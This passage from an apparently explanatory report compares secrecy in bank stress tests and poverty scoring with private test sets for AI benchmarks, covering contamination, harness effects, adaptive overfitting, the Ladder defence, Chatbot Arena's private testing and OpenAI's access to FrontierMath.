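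*Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (Glasserman and Tangirala, 2015) examined four rounds of published results. For banks that took part in both 2013 and 2014, projected losses in the two years were almost perfectly correlated. The 2014 test included two recession scenarios, one more severe than the other. At the average bank, a straight-line relationship between loss rates in the two scenarios explained 96% of the variation across types of loan. Bank of America's loss rates were simply a little over 25% higher in the harsher scenario, although each scenario specified 28 economic variables over nine quarters.

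Some of the correlation between years may exist only because the largest banks lose the most dollars in every test. More importantly, a bank can predict its result without knowing how to improve it. A bank with projected losses of $6 billion last year might reasonably expect about $6 billion again if it continues as before. To game the test, it has to know how replacing some of its loans with others would change its projected losses.

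The Federal Reserve's published results showed banks which broad categories of loans its models treated as risky. In 2014 the average projected loss rate was 4.6% on ordinary mortgages and 9.5% on commercial property loans. But the rate on commercial property loans ranged from 4.8% at one bank to 26.2% at another, and a bank couldn't tell from these figures how much of the gap came from the borrowers, the buildings or the terms of the loans. Secrecy therefore did more to prevent gaming within a category than between categories, at least until the Federal Reserve began publishing more detail in 2019.

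Flannery also argues that banks predicted their requirements well. Only six of 35 banks had to reduce their planned payouts after the 2018 test, and two of 18 revised their plans in 2019. He acknowledges that banks might instead have held large cushions because they were unsure of the result.

This can be reconciled with the Bank Policy Institute's complaint about unpredictable swings if banks could predict whether they would pass but not their exact buffers. That difference became more important in 2020. Before then, a bank with plenty of capital could misjudge its result by half a percentage point and still pass. Now the same error makes its forecast of its capital requirement wrong by half a point, unless the bank is at the 2.5% floor.

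Researchers have also looked for signs that the secret models influenced lending. Flannery describes two studies that used tests from 2013 to 2016, one by Barrett and Berrospide and the other by himself and colleagues. Neither study found that loan growth depended on the gap between the Federal Reserve's projection of a bank's capital and the bank's own. Secrecy may have prevented banks from adjusting their lending to the models, or banks may have had little interest in doing so. The gap is also a crude measure, because it doesn't identify the loans on which the two projections differ.

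Other research Flannery cites suggests that banks did respond. Covas, a Bank Policy Institute economist, argued that the test implied too high a capital requirement for small business loans and that banks had cut back on these loans. Cortés and colleagues found that tested banks either charged more for such loans or made fewer of them, while smaller banks filled the gap. Banks may have responded to what they could infer from past results, but these studies cannot show how much more they would have responded if they had known the full equations.

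Secrecy about dates may have done more to prevent window dressing. The Federal Reserve measured banks' loans on 31 December every year, but it varied the date for trading positions and announced it afterwards. For the 2019 test, it told banks in March that it would use their positions from the previous 5 November. A bank could have kept its trading risk low for months in case the date fell in that period, but that would have cost far more than selling a portfolio for a day. Outsiders could still check the models, because they didn't need to know the date in advance.

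### When disclosure is costly

How hard each measure is to fake matters more than how many measures an evaluator publishes. The Kenyan participants could send a text for almost nothing, but getting other people to call them was harder. Similarly, banks can buy a derivative in minutes but may need years to replace their mortgages. A regulator could therefore publish its mortgage model with less risk of gaming than if it published how it treats hedges.

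An evaluator can also make lying harder, even for people who know the formula, by checking their answers against other records. When Colombia began a second Census of the Poor in 2003, it kept the new formula secret, but Camacho and Conover cite research showing that people manipulated their answers anyway. For a later version, the government changed the formula again and arranged to check answers against 34 public and private databases, according to Karisma, a Colombian digital rights group.

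A sharp threshold makes small changes valuable. A Colombian family with a score of 48 could gain health insurance if an official altered a single answer. Flannery notes that international capital rules once required no capital for a bank's promise to lend if the promise lasted less than a year, so banks made many 364-day promises. Shortening a promise by a day or two barely changed its risk but removed the whole capital requirement.

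The stress capital buffer rises gradually with a bank's projected losses, so a small change in the result matters less than it could under a pass mark. But more banks have a reason to game the test, because any bank whose buffer is above the 2.5% floor can save some capital by lowering its projected losses. Under a pass mark, a bank that was certain to pass would gain nothing from a better score.

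Gaming can also grow when the evaluator leaves the rule unchanged. In Colombia, the drop at the threshold almost doubled between 1998 and 2001 under the same formula. Regularly re-estimating the rule to counter this can work badly, as Björkegren and colleagues show with a computer simulation of a case they chose because the most informative behaviour was also the easiest to fake. The standard rule had an average squared error of 0.27 before people responded to it and 3,961 afterwards. Re-estimating the rule once, and letting people respond again, reduced the error to 626. After a thousand rounds it was 1.96, still slightly worse than the 1.94 that the robust rule achieved immediately.

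When the simulated evaluator used only the latest data, it never settled on a rule. Once people had faked the behaviour, it no longer predicted much, so the next rule gave it little weight. People then stopped faking it, so it became informative again and the following rule gave it a large weight.

A bank regulator has a further difficulty, because it can't check after every round for the model errors that matter. If banks moved into loans whose recession losses the model underestimates, the Federal Reserve could re-estimate the model every year and still find nothing wrong until a recession came. Until then, it would have to rely on its own analysts and outside critics to find the error.

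## Private test sets for AI models and the gaps they reveal

An AI evaluator can find out whether its test still works at any time, without waiting for a recession as a bank regulator must. It can write new questions and compare a model's score on them with its score on the published ones. The difference shows how much of the benchmark score disappears when the test is unfamiliar.

### How public questions lose their value

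Developers train language models on text from the web, where a popular benchmark appears many times, in its original files, copies and discussions of the answers. A developer can therefore train a model on test questions, which is called contamination, without meaning to cheat. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy (2026) ran a text-matching check on 513 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and classed 13.8% of them as contaminated. Reddy estimated that contamination raised scores by 3 to 5 percentage points, depending on the subject.

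In an experiment for *CoEval* (2026), researchers contaminated a small model on purpose. They trained it to memorize 200 public science questions, then tested it on those and on 100 new questions that called for the same skills:

| | Public questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.5% | 53% |
| After training | 100% | 74% |

The training raised the public score by 37.5 points and the score on new questions by 21. So the model had learned some science, and the other 16 or so points of the public gain came from gaming. With only 100 new questions, these figures could easily be off by several points.

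A private test set protects against contamination only while its questions stay private. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation and grammar benchmark with a private test set, points out that evaluators can sometimes detect contamination afterwards but cannot undo it.

Hiding the questions doesn't stop a developer from training a model on similar ones. If a computer can check the answers, a model can write new puzzles like the public examples, solve them, and train on the solutions that pass the check. The developer can repeat this until the model has seen something close to almost any puzzle the hidden set might contain. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, the NVIDIA team that won the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition used computer-generated puzzles and scored 24%. An early version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1 after training on that benchmark's public tasks, as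 reported in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*.

The ARC Prize Foundation believes that the developers of leading commercial models have also trained on large numbers of similar puzzles, intentionally or not. It cites as evidence that Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's own number code for colours, such as 3 for green, although the prompt never mentioned it. This suggests that Gemini was trained on ARC data, but that data could have been the public tasks, which anyone may use.

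Whether such practice is gaming depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. A model that practises on thousands of algebra problems and then solves new ones has learned algebra. But the ARC benchmarks are meant to measure how well a system handles problems it was not prepared for, so practice defeats their purpose even if the model never sees a hidden task.

Developers can also inflate a score by choosing which model to release. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, each of which would answer 70% of all possible questions correctly. On a public test of 400 questions, luck will spread their scores by a few points, and the best of the 20 will typically get about 74%. If the developer releases that version and advertises its score, about 4 points of that score come from luck.

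A private set corrects this if the developer sees private scores only after choosing a version, because the chosen version will then score about 70%. If the evaluator returns a private score for every version, the developer can choose by that score instead, and the private set becomes unreliable in the same way. The ARC competitions allowed about 10,000 evaluations over four years, according to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025).

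### Three ways to divide a benchmark

Evaluators increasingly use private test sets to limit these problems. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, added more private sets to its main index after OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. The table compares three benchmarks whose makers have described their use of private sets in some detail.

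| Set | Who sees the items | Who runs the models | What the makers publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 public, 25 games | Anyone | Anyone | The games and recordings of models playing them |
| ARC-AGI-3 semi-private, 55 games | ARC Prize, and model companies' computers during a test | ARC Prize | Total scores and costs |
| ARC-AGI-3 private, 55 games | ARC Prize and a few trusted parties | The competition's organizers | Competition scores |
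| Humanity's Last Exam public, 2,500 questions | Anyone | Anyone | The questions and models' scores |
| Humanity's Last Exam private | The makers | The makers | No scores in the main results |
| SWE-bench Pro public, 731 problems | Anyone | Anyone | The problems and models' scores |
| SWE-bench Pro held-out, 858 problems | The makers | The makers | No scores in the 2025 paper |
| SWE-bench Pro commercial, 276 problems | The makers and the firms that supplied the code | The makers | Models' scores |

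ARC Prize gave the hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 different rules and mechanics from the public ones, so that practising on the public set helps less. Under its testing policy, it tries to keep the semi-private games useful as tests by forbidding companies to retain its data and by switching off web search, which could reveal the tasks to outsiders. It also releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. Donors, who include AI companies, get no special access to the hidden games. ARC Prize says that its tests are not a tool for developing models, so companies should not expect repeated rounds of feedback.

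Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built *Humanity's Last Exam* from difficult academic questions contributed by nearly 1,000 experts. The team first put each proposed question to several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models could not answer, and these went on to human reviewers. The team published 2,500 questions and kept a private set to check whether models were overfitting to the public ones.

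Here the test's makers score models on the public questions and use the private ones to check for contamination. Anyone can rerun the public test and look for faulty questions, which nobody outside ARC Prize can do with its hidden games. But a contaminated model can keep a high public score until the makers run the private check and announce the result.

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) gives a model the code of a real software project and a description of a bug or missing feature. The model must change the code so that it passes a set of tests. The public and held-out problems come from 23 open-source projects with "copyleft" licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code. The researchers chose these projects because they expect the licences to deter AI companies from training on the code. This protection is weaker than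 secrecy because the code is still on the web.

The commercial problems come from 18 private codebases that the makers bought from startups, so no AI company could have collected this code from the web. But models such as GPT-5 run on their developers' computers, and testing them presumably meant sending the problems there. This set is therefore closer to ARC Prize's semi-private set than to its private one.

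### Why a gap may not mean gaming

GPT-5 solved 41.8% of SWE-bench Pro's public problems but only 15.7% of the commercial ones. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% and 9.1%. Because the two sets may not be equally hard, these gaps of 26 and 34 points are not strong evidence that the models benefited from seeing the public code. Deng and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the difficulty of working with business software, which could produce the same gap in a model that had never seen any of the code.

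The held-out set would allow a better comparison. It mirrors the public set but comes from different projects, so a gap between them would be harder to attribute to the type of software. Deng and colleagues are saving it to check for overfitting later. If they had also published scores on it in 2025, before developers had much time to train on the public problems, readers would know how large a gap to expect from a model that wasn't trained on those problems.

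Such a baseline matters because evaluators can be wrong about which set is harder. In April 2026, the *ARC-AGI-3* paper described the public games as deliberately easier than the hidden ones. In its later testing policy, ARC Prize calls the public games harder than the semi-private ones and expects lower scores on them. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% in the official ranking, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). That gap is expected if the public games are easier, but if they are harder, it might suggest that the model had trained on them.

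Chance alone can also produce a gap between public and private scores. When ARC Prize checks an outside team's ARC-AGI-2 result, it accepts the score if the public and semi-private results are within 3 points of each other. Each set has 120 tasks, so a system with a 70% chance of solving each task in either set would exceed that limit more than half the time.

Public and private tests are sometimes run differently. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that scored 72.9% on the semi-private set, then the highest score on ARC Prize's ranking. The rule against retaining data, which protects the hidden tasks, made the system less accurate than in its public run, apparently because the rule restricted how the system could use coding tools. Part of any gap between the two scores therefore comes from this rule.

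Researchers can separate gaming from difficulty by using a matched set, which contains new items of the same kind and difficulty as the public ones. Since nobody can match difficulty perfectly, they can also test a clean model that has not seen either set, and subtract its gap:

inflation = (suspect model's public score − its score on new items) − (clean model's public score − its score on new items)

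In the *CoEval* experiment, the contaminated model's gap was 26 points and the clean model's was about 10, leaving 16 points of inflation. Without the clean model, the researchers would have attributed all 26 points to memorization. The method also requires both models to take the test under the same conditions.

ARC Prize has made its hidden games unlike the public ones, which makes practice on the public games less useful but also means the hidden games can no longer serve as a matched set. The organization says it watches whether the gap between public and semi-private scores narrows over time, which could mean that the hidden games are leaking. But the gap would also narrow if a model became good enough to solve nearly everything in both sets.

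### What the comparisons have found

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) was an early large comparison of this kind. Researchers wrote more than 1,000 new problems, called GSM1k, in the style of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and gave both sets to the same models with the same instructions. The largest drop was 8 points, for Yi-6B-Chat, which fell from 43.7% on GSM8K to 35.7% on GSM1k. Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 75.2% to 69.0%. With this many problems, luck is unlikely to explain such large drops, but part of them could be because the new problems were slightly harder.

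Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared how each of 47 public models answered 3,691 questions from GSM8K and three other benchmarks with how it answered reworded versions. A model that had only memorized the original wording should do worse on the reworded questions.

The HellaSwag benchmark asks for the most plausible ending to a short passage. When its questions were reworded, clean models, which had not been trained on the test, lost about 21 points because the new wording was harder for all models. Without a clean model for comparison, the researchers would have reported severe contamination where there may have been none.

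They tested their method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions. After subtracting the clean model's gap, they found that scores in the main group were inflated by an average of 19 points. Two models trained only on legitimate practice questions showed almost no inflation. The method failed to detect models trained on the reworded questions, because those models had memorized the versions that were supposed to be unfamiliar, so the reworded questions have to stay private too. Comparing those models' scores on the reworded questions with their scores on entirely new ones did reveal a gap of 33 points.

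Among the 47 public models, the typical corrected gap was zero. Only a few gaps exceeded 3.5 points, and the largest was 16 points, for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K. When Xiao and Cheng ranked the models by their scores on reworded questions, the order barely changed (correlation 0.997), and no model moved more than three places. But one of the deliberately contaminated models, when added to the ranking, fell 17 places on GSM8K.

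They conclude that contamination raises most models' scores by similar amounts and so rarely changes the order. Their evidence is better for the order than for the amounts. The clean model was a version of Meta's Llama 2, and if it had memorized some of the questions too, subtracting its gap would hide any inflation that all the models shared. A correlation near 1 is easier to reach when a ranking includes both very weak and very strong models, and a change of three places would matter a great deal to a company competing for first. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

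*GIM* (2026) is a more recent benchmark, with public and private halves, of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking. Across 47 models and settings, ability estimates from the two halves had a correlation of about 0.97, and no model did conspicuously better on the public half. Developers had probably had little chance to train on the public tasks, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the private set deters gaming. But it shows that the two halves are well matched, which will make a gap in later models easier to interpret.

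Researchers have found larger effects in programming tests. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from well-known open-source projects. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), human experts gave models part of a problem's description but none of the code. On more than 65% of the problems, each model produced specific details the experts had not given it, such as which file needed changing. On more than 18%, it recalled parts of the actual solution or its tests.

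Chen and colleagues then disguised the projects without changing what the software did. They renamed files and functions, so that "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite", for example. They also reordered the code, rewrote the part near the bug and reworded the problem. All four models they tested solved fewer problems:

| Model | Original code | Disguised code |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% |
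| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |

Gemini's drop of 14.4 points is not directly comparable with the others, because the researchers tested it only on the 300 problems with the strongest signs of memorization. For the other models, the new names caused most of the drop, while rewording the problem had little or no effect.

The disguise might have lowered scores simply by making the code harder to understand. To check this, Chen and colleagues applied it to 110 problems that appeared after GPT-5.4-mini's release, which the model could not have memorized. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. On the older problems, the disguise had reduced the number it solved by about a quarter, which here would have been a drop of four or five problems. The result supports memorization as the explanation, but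 19 solved problems from one model are not much evidence.

The drop may not all be due to gaming. In one example from Django, a popular tool for building websites, the model needed 37 steps to fix the original code and 217 to fix the disguised version, but it submitted the same solution both times. Human programmers also work faster on a project they know. That familiarity is a real advantage if an evaluator wants to know how well a model can maintain Django, but it makes the original score too high as an estimate of how the model will do with a company's private code.

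### One model, one day, two scores

A score can depend heavily on how the evaluator runs the test, even if nobody has seen the questions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for OpenAI's new model on the same 55 semi-private games with two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes information between the model and the test, and it controls what the model can remember from one move to the next.

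The "Standard" harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. The model can write notes to itself, but it has to decide what to put in them. The "Provider Adapter" harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it grows too long. ARC Prize tested both at six levels of reasoning effort:

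| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Even with no reasoning effort, it scored far higher with the Provider Adapter than with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

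OpenAI had complained about the test conditions in July. The official harness at the time discarded a model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

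OpenAI stood to benefit from the higher number, but its explanation is plausible, and the later results with Astra support it. The Standard harness shows how models compare when they all use the same basic tools, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it, so neither is simply the correct one.

Some harnesses, though, do part of the model's work. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes one that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general settings that are available to all customers and weren't developed for the benchmark. He rejects harnesses that were built to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. Outsiders can apply this distinction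 only if they know what the harness does.

They also need to know which harness produced each score. In its launch announcement, OpenAI reported a score of 99.9% for Astra. Many reports compared this with Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness, the Standard one. The Next Web made the same comparison and later corrected it. Astra's apparent lead of 92 points falls to 55 when both models use the Standard harness, so the change of harness accounted for 37 points.

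A company that can choose its test conditions can also run a test several times and report only the best result, which Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy call "benchmaxxing". The 99.9% was the best of Astra's six Provider Adapter results, but ARC Prize published all six, so readers can see that they differ by at most 3 points. Readers can also see that, under the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort. Luck may explain some of that difference, because ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run rather than an average.

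ARC Prize's testing policy limits each semi-private run to $10,000, but the published costs of Astra's 12 runs were all above $17,000, and the highest was almost $50,000. The higher spending doesn't explain Astra's better score with the Provider Adapter, since those runs were cheaper. But a reader comparing Astra with a model that ARC Prize tested within the limit would want to know that Astra's runs exceeded it, and ARC Prize could disclose this without revealing any hidden games.

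## How hidden tests leak through scores and privileged access

A test set can lose its value even if it never appears on the web. Developers learn a little about the hidden items from every score an evaluator returns, and some developers receive more scores than others or see the items themselves. How long the items stay secret therefore depends on what the evaluator shares and with whom.

### Working out hidden answers from scores

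Suppose a hidden test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions, and the evaluator reports the exact score for any set of answers. A contestant can change one answer at a time, resubmit, and see from the score whether the new answer is right. After 4,001 submissions, the contestant has the whole answer key without solving any of the questions.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that pays off much sooner. With 400 submissions it works like this:

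1. The contestant submits 400 sets of random answers. Each should score about 50%, but luck puts roughly half of them slightly higher.
2. The contestant keeps the 200 or so sets that beat 50%. On average they agree with the answer key on about 50.6% of the questions.
3. For each question, the contestant picks the answer that most of the 200 sets give. The slight agreements add up, and the combined answers score about 57%.

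The contestant can still only guess on any other questions, so all 7 extra points come from gaming. Blum and Hardt tried the attack on 4,000 random labels. The scoring method used by Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions, gave the combined answers a strongly inflated score.

This is an extreme form of adaptive overfitting, fitting a system to a hidden test by using the scores it returns to choose later submissions. An honest developer can overfit this way by accident, because a team that keeps every change that raises its score will keep some real improvements and some changes that happened to suit those particular questions. A bank trying to infer the Federal Reserve's models this way would have had to wait a year for each new result.

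### The best of 27 equal variants

A developer can also gain from luck alone by publishing only the best score among several equally good variants of a model. Suppose a developer tests 27 such variants once each. The standard error is the typical amount by which luck shifts a score. A single variant has about a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard errors above its true level, but the chance that at least one of the 27 does so is about 46%. On average, the highest of the 27 scores is 2.0 standard errors above the variants' true level.

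The gain is nearly 5 points on the previous section's 400-question test. It grows slowly with the number of variants, from about 1.5 standard errors for 10 variants to about 2.5 for 100.

### Fixed and adaptive submissions

The gain from luck stays small if the developer chooses all its submissions before seeing any scores. Blum and Hardt show that the largest error among k such submissions to a test of n items grows only like √(log k / n). With 4,000 items and 400 submissions, there is a 95% chance that all the scores are within 3.5 points of their true values. With 1,600 submissions, the margin rises only to 3.7 points.

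If the developer chooses each submission based on earlier scores, the error can grow in proportion to √(k / n). Quadrupling the number of submissions then doubles the error, so 1,600 submissions instead of 400 would raise the random guesser's score by about 14 points instead of 7.

The table compares these two formulas with the one for the Ladder, Blum and Hardt's remedy. It leaves out constant factors, so it shows how fast the errors grow but not how large they are.

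| 4,000 test items | Formula | 400 submissions | 1,600 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions fixed in advance | √(log k / n) | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Adaptive, with the Ladder | (log k / n)^(1/3) | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Adaptive, with exact scores | √(k / n) | 0.32 | 0.63 |

### The Ladder

The Ladder reports a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by more than a set margin. Suppose the margin is 1 point and the contestant's best score is 70%. A submission that scores 70.6% gets the reply "70%", as a worse one would. A submission that scores 71.4% gets the reply "71%", because the Ladder also rounds scores, in this case to the nearest point.

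The contestant therefore learns very little from most submissions. Of 1,600 sets of random answers, only about eight on average beat all the earlier ones, and fewer do so by a clear margin. The contestant can't tell which of the others were slightly better than chance, and so has almost nothing to combine.

Earlier research had shown that no practical algorithm can give accurate scores for an unlimited series of adaptive submissions. The Ladder avoids this limit by keeping an accurate score only for the best submission so far and giving no separate score for the rest. Blum and Hardt also describe a version that sets the margin automatically, based on the variation between the results of the new submission and the previous best.

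They replayed 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition, in which 200 teams predicted the quality of photographs. The Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's method, and the differences were no larger than chance would explain. This suggests that the Ladder does little harm to honest contestants. The replay doesn't show how well the Ladder prevents overfitting in practice, because the original competition, with only about nine submissions per team, had very little overfitting.

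The protection also weakens if one contestant opens many accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed for a given accuracy rises in proportion to the number of accounts, so if a contestant has ten accounts, the organizer needs about ten times as many items. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness that leads to severe overfitting when the test set is small, a problem for benchmarks with only 50 or 100 hidden items.

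### Why Kaggle saw little overfitting

Real contestants have overfit to public leaderboards much less than the theory allows. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) recounts that a large 2019 study of Kaggle competitions by Roelofs and others found little evidence of substantial overfitting, even though teams had tested against the same public leaderboard many times.

Kaggle's rules probably help. Kaggle limits how often teams can submit and bases the final ranking on a separate part of the test data, whose scores it withholds until the competition ends. Fitting a system to the public leaderboard therefore gains a team nothing and may lose it the prize. Blum and Hardt suggest another reason, which is that contestants who use the leaderboard only to check whether a new version is clearly better than their last one are in effect applying the Ladder to themselves.

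The more recent *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* studies a related problem, in which developers repeatedly adjust a model's settings to improve its score on the same validation data. In about 60% of the runs, this did no harm. In the rest, the final settings did worse on new data than settings found earlier. The risk depended on the type of model, and neural networks were among the more vulnerable. Tasks with many possible answers were more resistant, which fits earlier theory.

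These results apply only partly to AI leaderboards, because an AI company can advertise a high score as soon as it appears, whereas a Kaggle contestant wins by doing well on data that nobody has tested against.

### Private testing in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has no fixed set of questions to hide. Visitors type in a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site then estimates each model's strength so that the chance of model A beating model B is

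A's strength / (A's strength + B's strength)

If A's strength is 3 and B's is 1, A should win 75% of the votes. The published score uses a different scale, similar to chess ratings, where a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the time.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They also collected a sample of contests between January and March 2025 to identify unreleased models appearing under false names. They found 10 from Google, none from academic laboratories, and 27 from Meta, which tested them shortly before releasing Llama 4. A provider could see the results privately and publish only the variant it preferred, and readers could not tell how many others it had tried.

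Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The researchers used Cohere's access to run their own test. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Chance could explain the gap between the identical copies, because each score was uncertain by about 20 points either way. But a company that published only the higher of those two scores would still gain four places by luck.

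Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain from testing more variants. They report a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. Both figures depend on how widely the simulated variants' scores were spread, so they are poor estimates of the gain on the real leaderboard.

Private testing also gives companies data. A company that runs its own models sees every prompt sent to them, and entering more variants in the Arena brings it more prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%. The site had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Open models were somewhat more likely to be dropped, which cut off their supply of new prompts.

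Old prompts are useful because visitors repeat themselves. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word the next month. To find out what a developer could gain from such data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model with different shares of Arena data. They compared each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, and also gave it MMLU, the multiple-choice test of academic subjects:

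| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. The model got better at answering the kind of prompt Arena users write, without knowing more about academic subjects. A language model judged the ArenaHard answers, so the experiment doesn't show how many points the model would have gained from human voters.

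### The operators' reply and the later rules

LMArena, which ran the site, disputed many of these findings. It said in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024 and was open to every provider, as far as capacity allowed. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. It also put the share of open models at 40.9%, close to the 38.6% that Singh and colleagues' figures imply once fully open-source models are included. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether the division was fair than about the data.

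LMArena's operators estimated that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each would raise the best score by only about 11 points, roughly the gain expected if the variants were equally good and differed only in luck. The gain would be larger if voters actually preferred some variants, but LMArena regards that additional gain as an improvement. The Decoder quotes the team as calling it "a positive thing" if private testing helps models satisfy millions of people's preferences.

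This is reasonable if the goal is to please Arena's voters, but less convincing if readers take the ranking as a measure of general ability. Meta's Llama 4 entry in April 2025 was a version customized to appeal to human voters. LMArena promised to add the public version to the leaderboard and said Meta should have made the customization clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025).

The operators also argued that the effect of luck disappears as new votes arrive. Suppose a variant is 20 points too high after 3,000 votes. If its next 3,000 votes reflect its true strength, the combined score is about 10 points too high, and a score based on the new votes alone doesn't have this bias.

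Arena has since based its rules on this correction. Under its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model tested anonymously gets a "preliminary" score until enough new votes come in after its release. Arena also publishes a list of retired models and logs changes to its method. Once it begins testing an already public model, it will publish the score whatever the result.

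But providers can still test several unreleased variants, see the results privately and withdraw the variants they don't want. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to limit each provider to a fixed number of variants at a time, perhaps three. Arena has adopted neither proposal, and it still shares conversations from private tests with the providers concerned. New votes remove the luck from a score but not any advantage a provider gained by training on what voters ask.

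### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

The research organization Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems that would take a specialist hours or days to solve, and kept nearly all of them unpublished. OpenAI reported a score of about 25% when it demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024, while earlier models had scored below 2%, according to Fortune (2025).

On the same day, Epoch AI revealed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. An Epoch AI contractor then complained on the discussion forum LessWrong that mathematicians had written problems without knowing who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologized in a reply to the post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. He said the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the funding or OpenAI's access to the data, and that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems.

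Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained in January 2025 that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and could see both the problems and the solutions. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch AI acknowledged that the contract had allowed it to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor, and that it should have done so more consistently.

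Besiroglu had earlier described a hold-out set that OpenAI had not seen and that would allow independent checks. The clarification described a weaker safeguard, in which Epoch AI would give OpenAI the set's 50 questions but withhold the solutions. Epoch AI was also still finishing the set, as bruce pointed out on the Effective Altruism Forum (*bruce's shortform*), so it could not have been used to check o3's score in December. The economist Paul Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that a proper test would use problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen in advance.

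Withholding the answers still makes cheating harder. A developer that has only the questions must solve them, or pay mathematicians to do so, before it can train a model on the solutions. But it can see which fields and methods the test covers and prepare training material to match.

None of this shows that OpenAI used the problems to improve o3, and the company denied doing so. But it could have benefited from having them without training on them. A developer with the questions and answers can score as many versions of a model as it likes and choose the best, while its competitors have to wait for Epoch AI to test theirs.

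Epoch AI's later results can't settle the matter because the tests differed. Epoch AI tested models on 290 problems, while OpenAI had used an earlier set of 180. OpenAI may also have used a better harness or given its model more computing time, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

OpenAI still has privileged access to FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, which describes the version released in June 2026, states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has "exclusive access to a subset". That version has 338 problems, 12 of them public. Readers now know about OpenAI's access, which they didn't in November 2024, but rival developers still don't have the same access.

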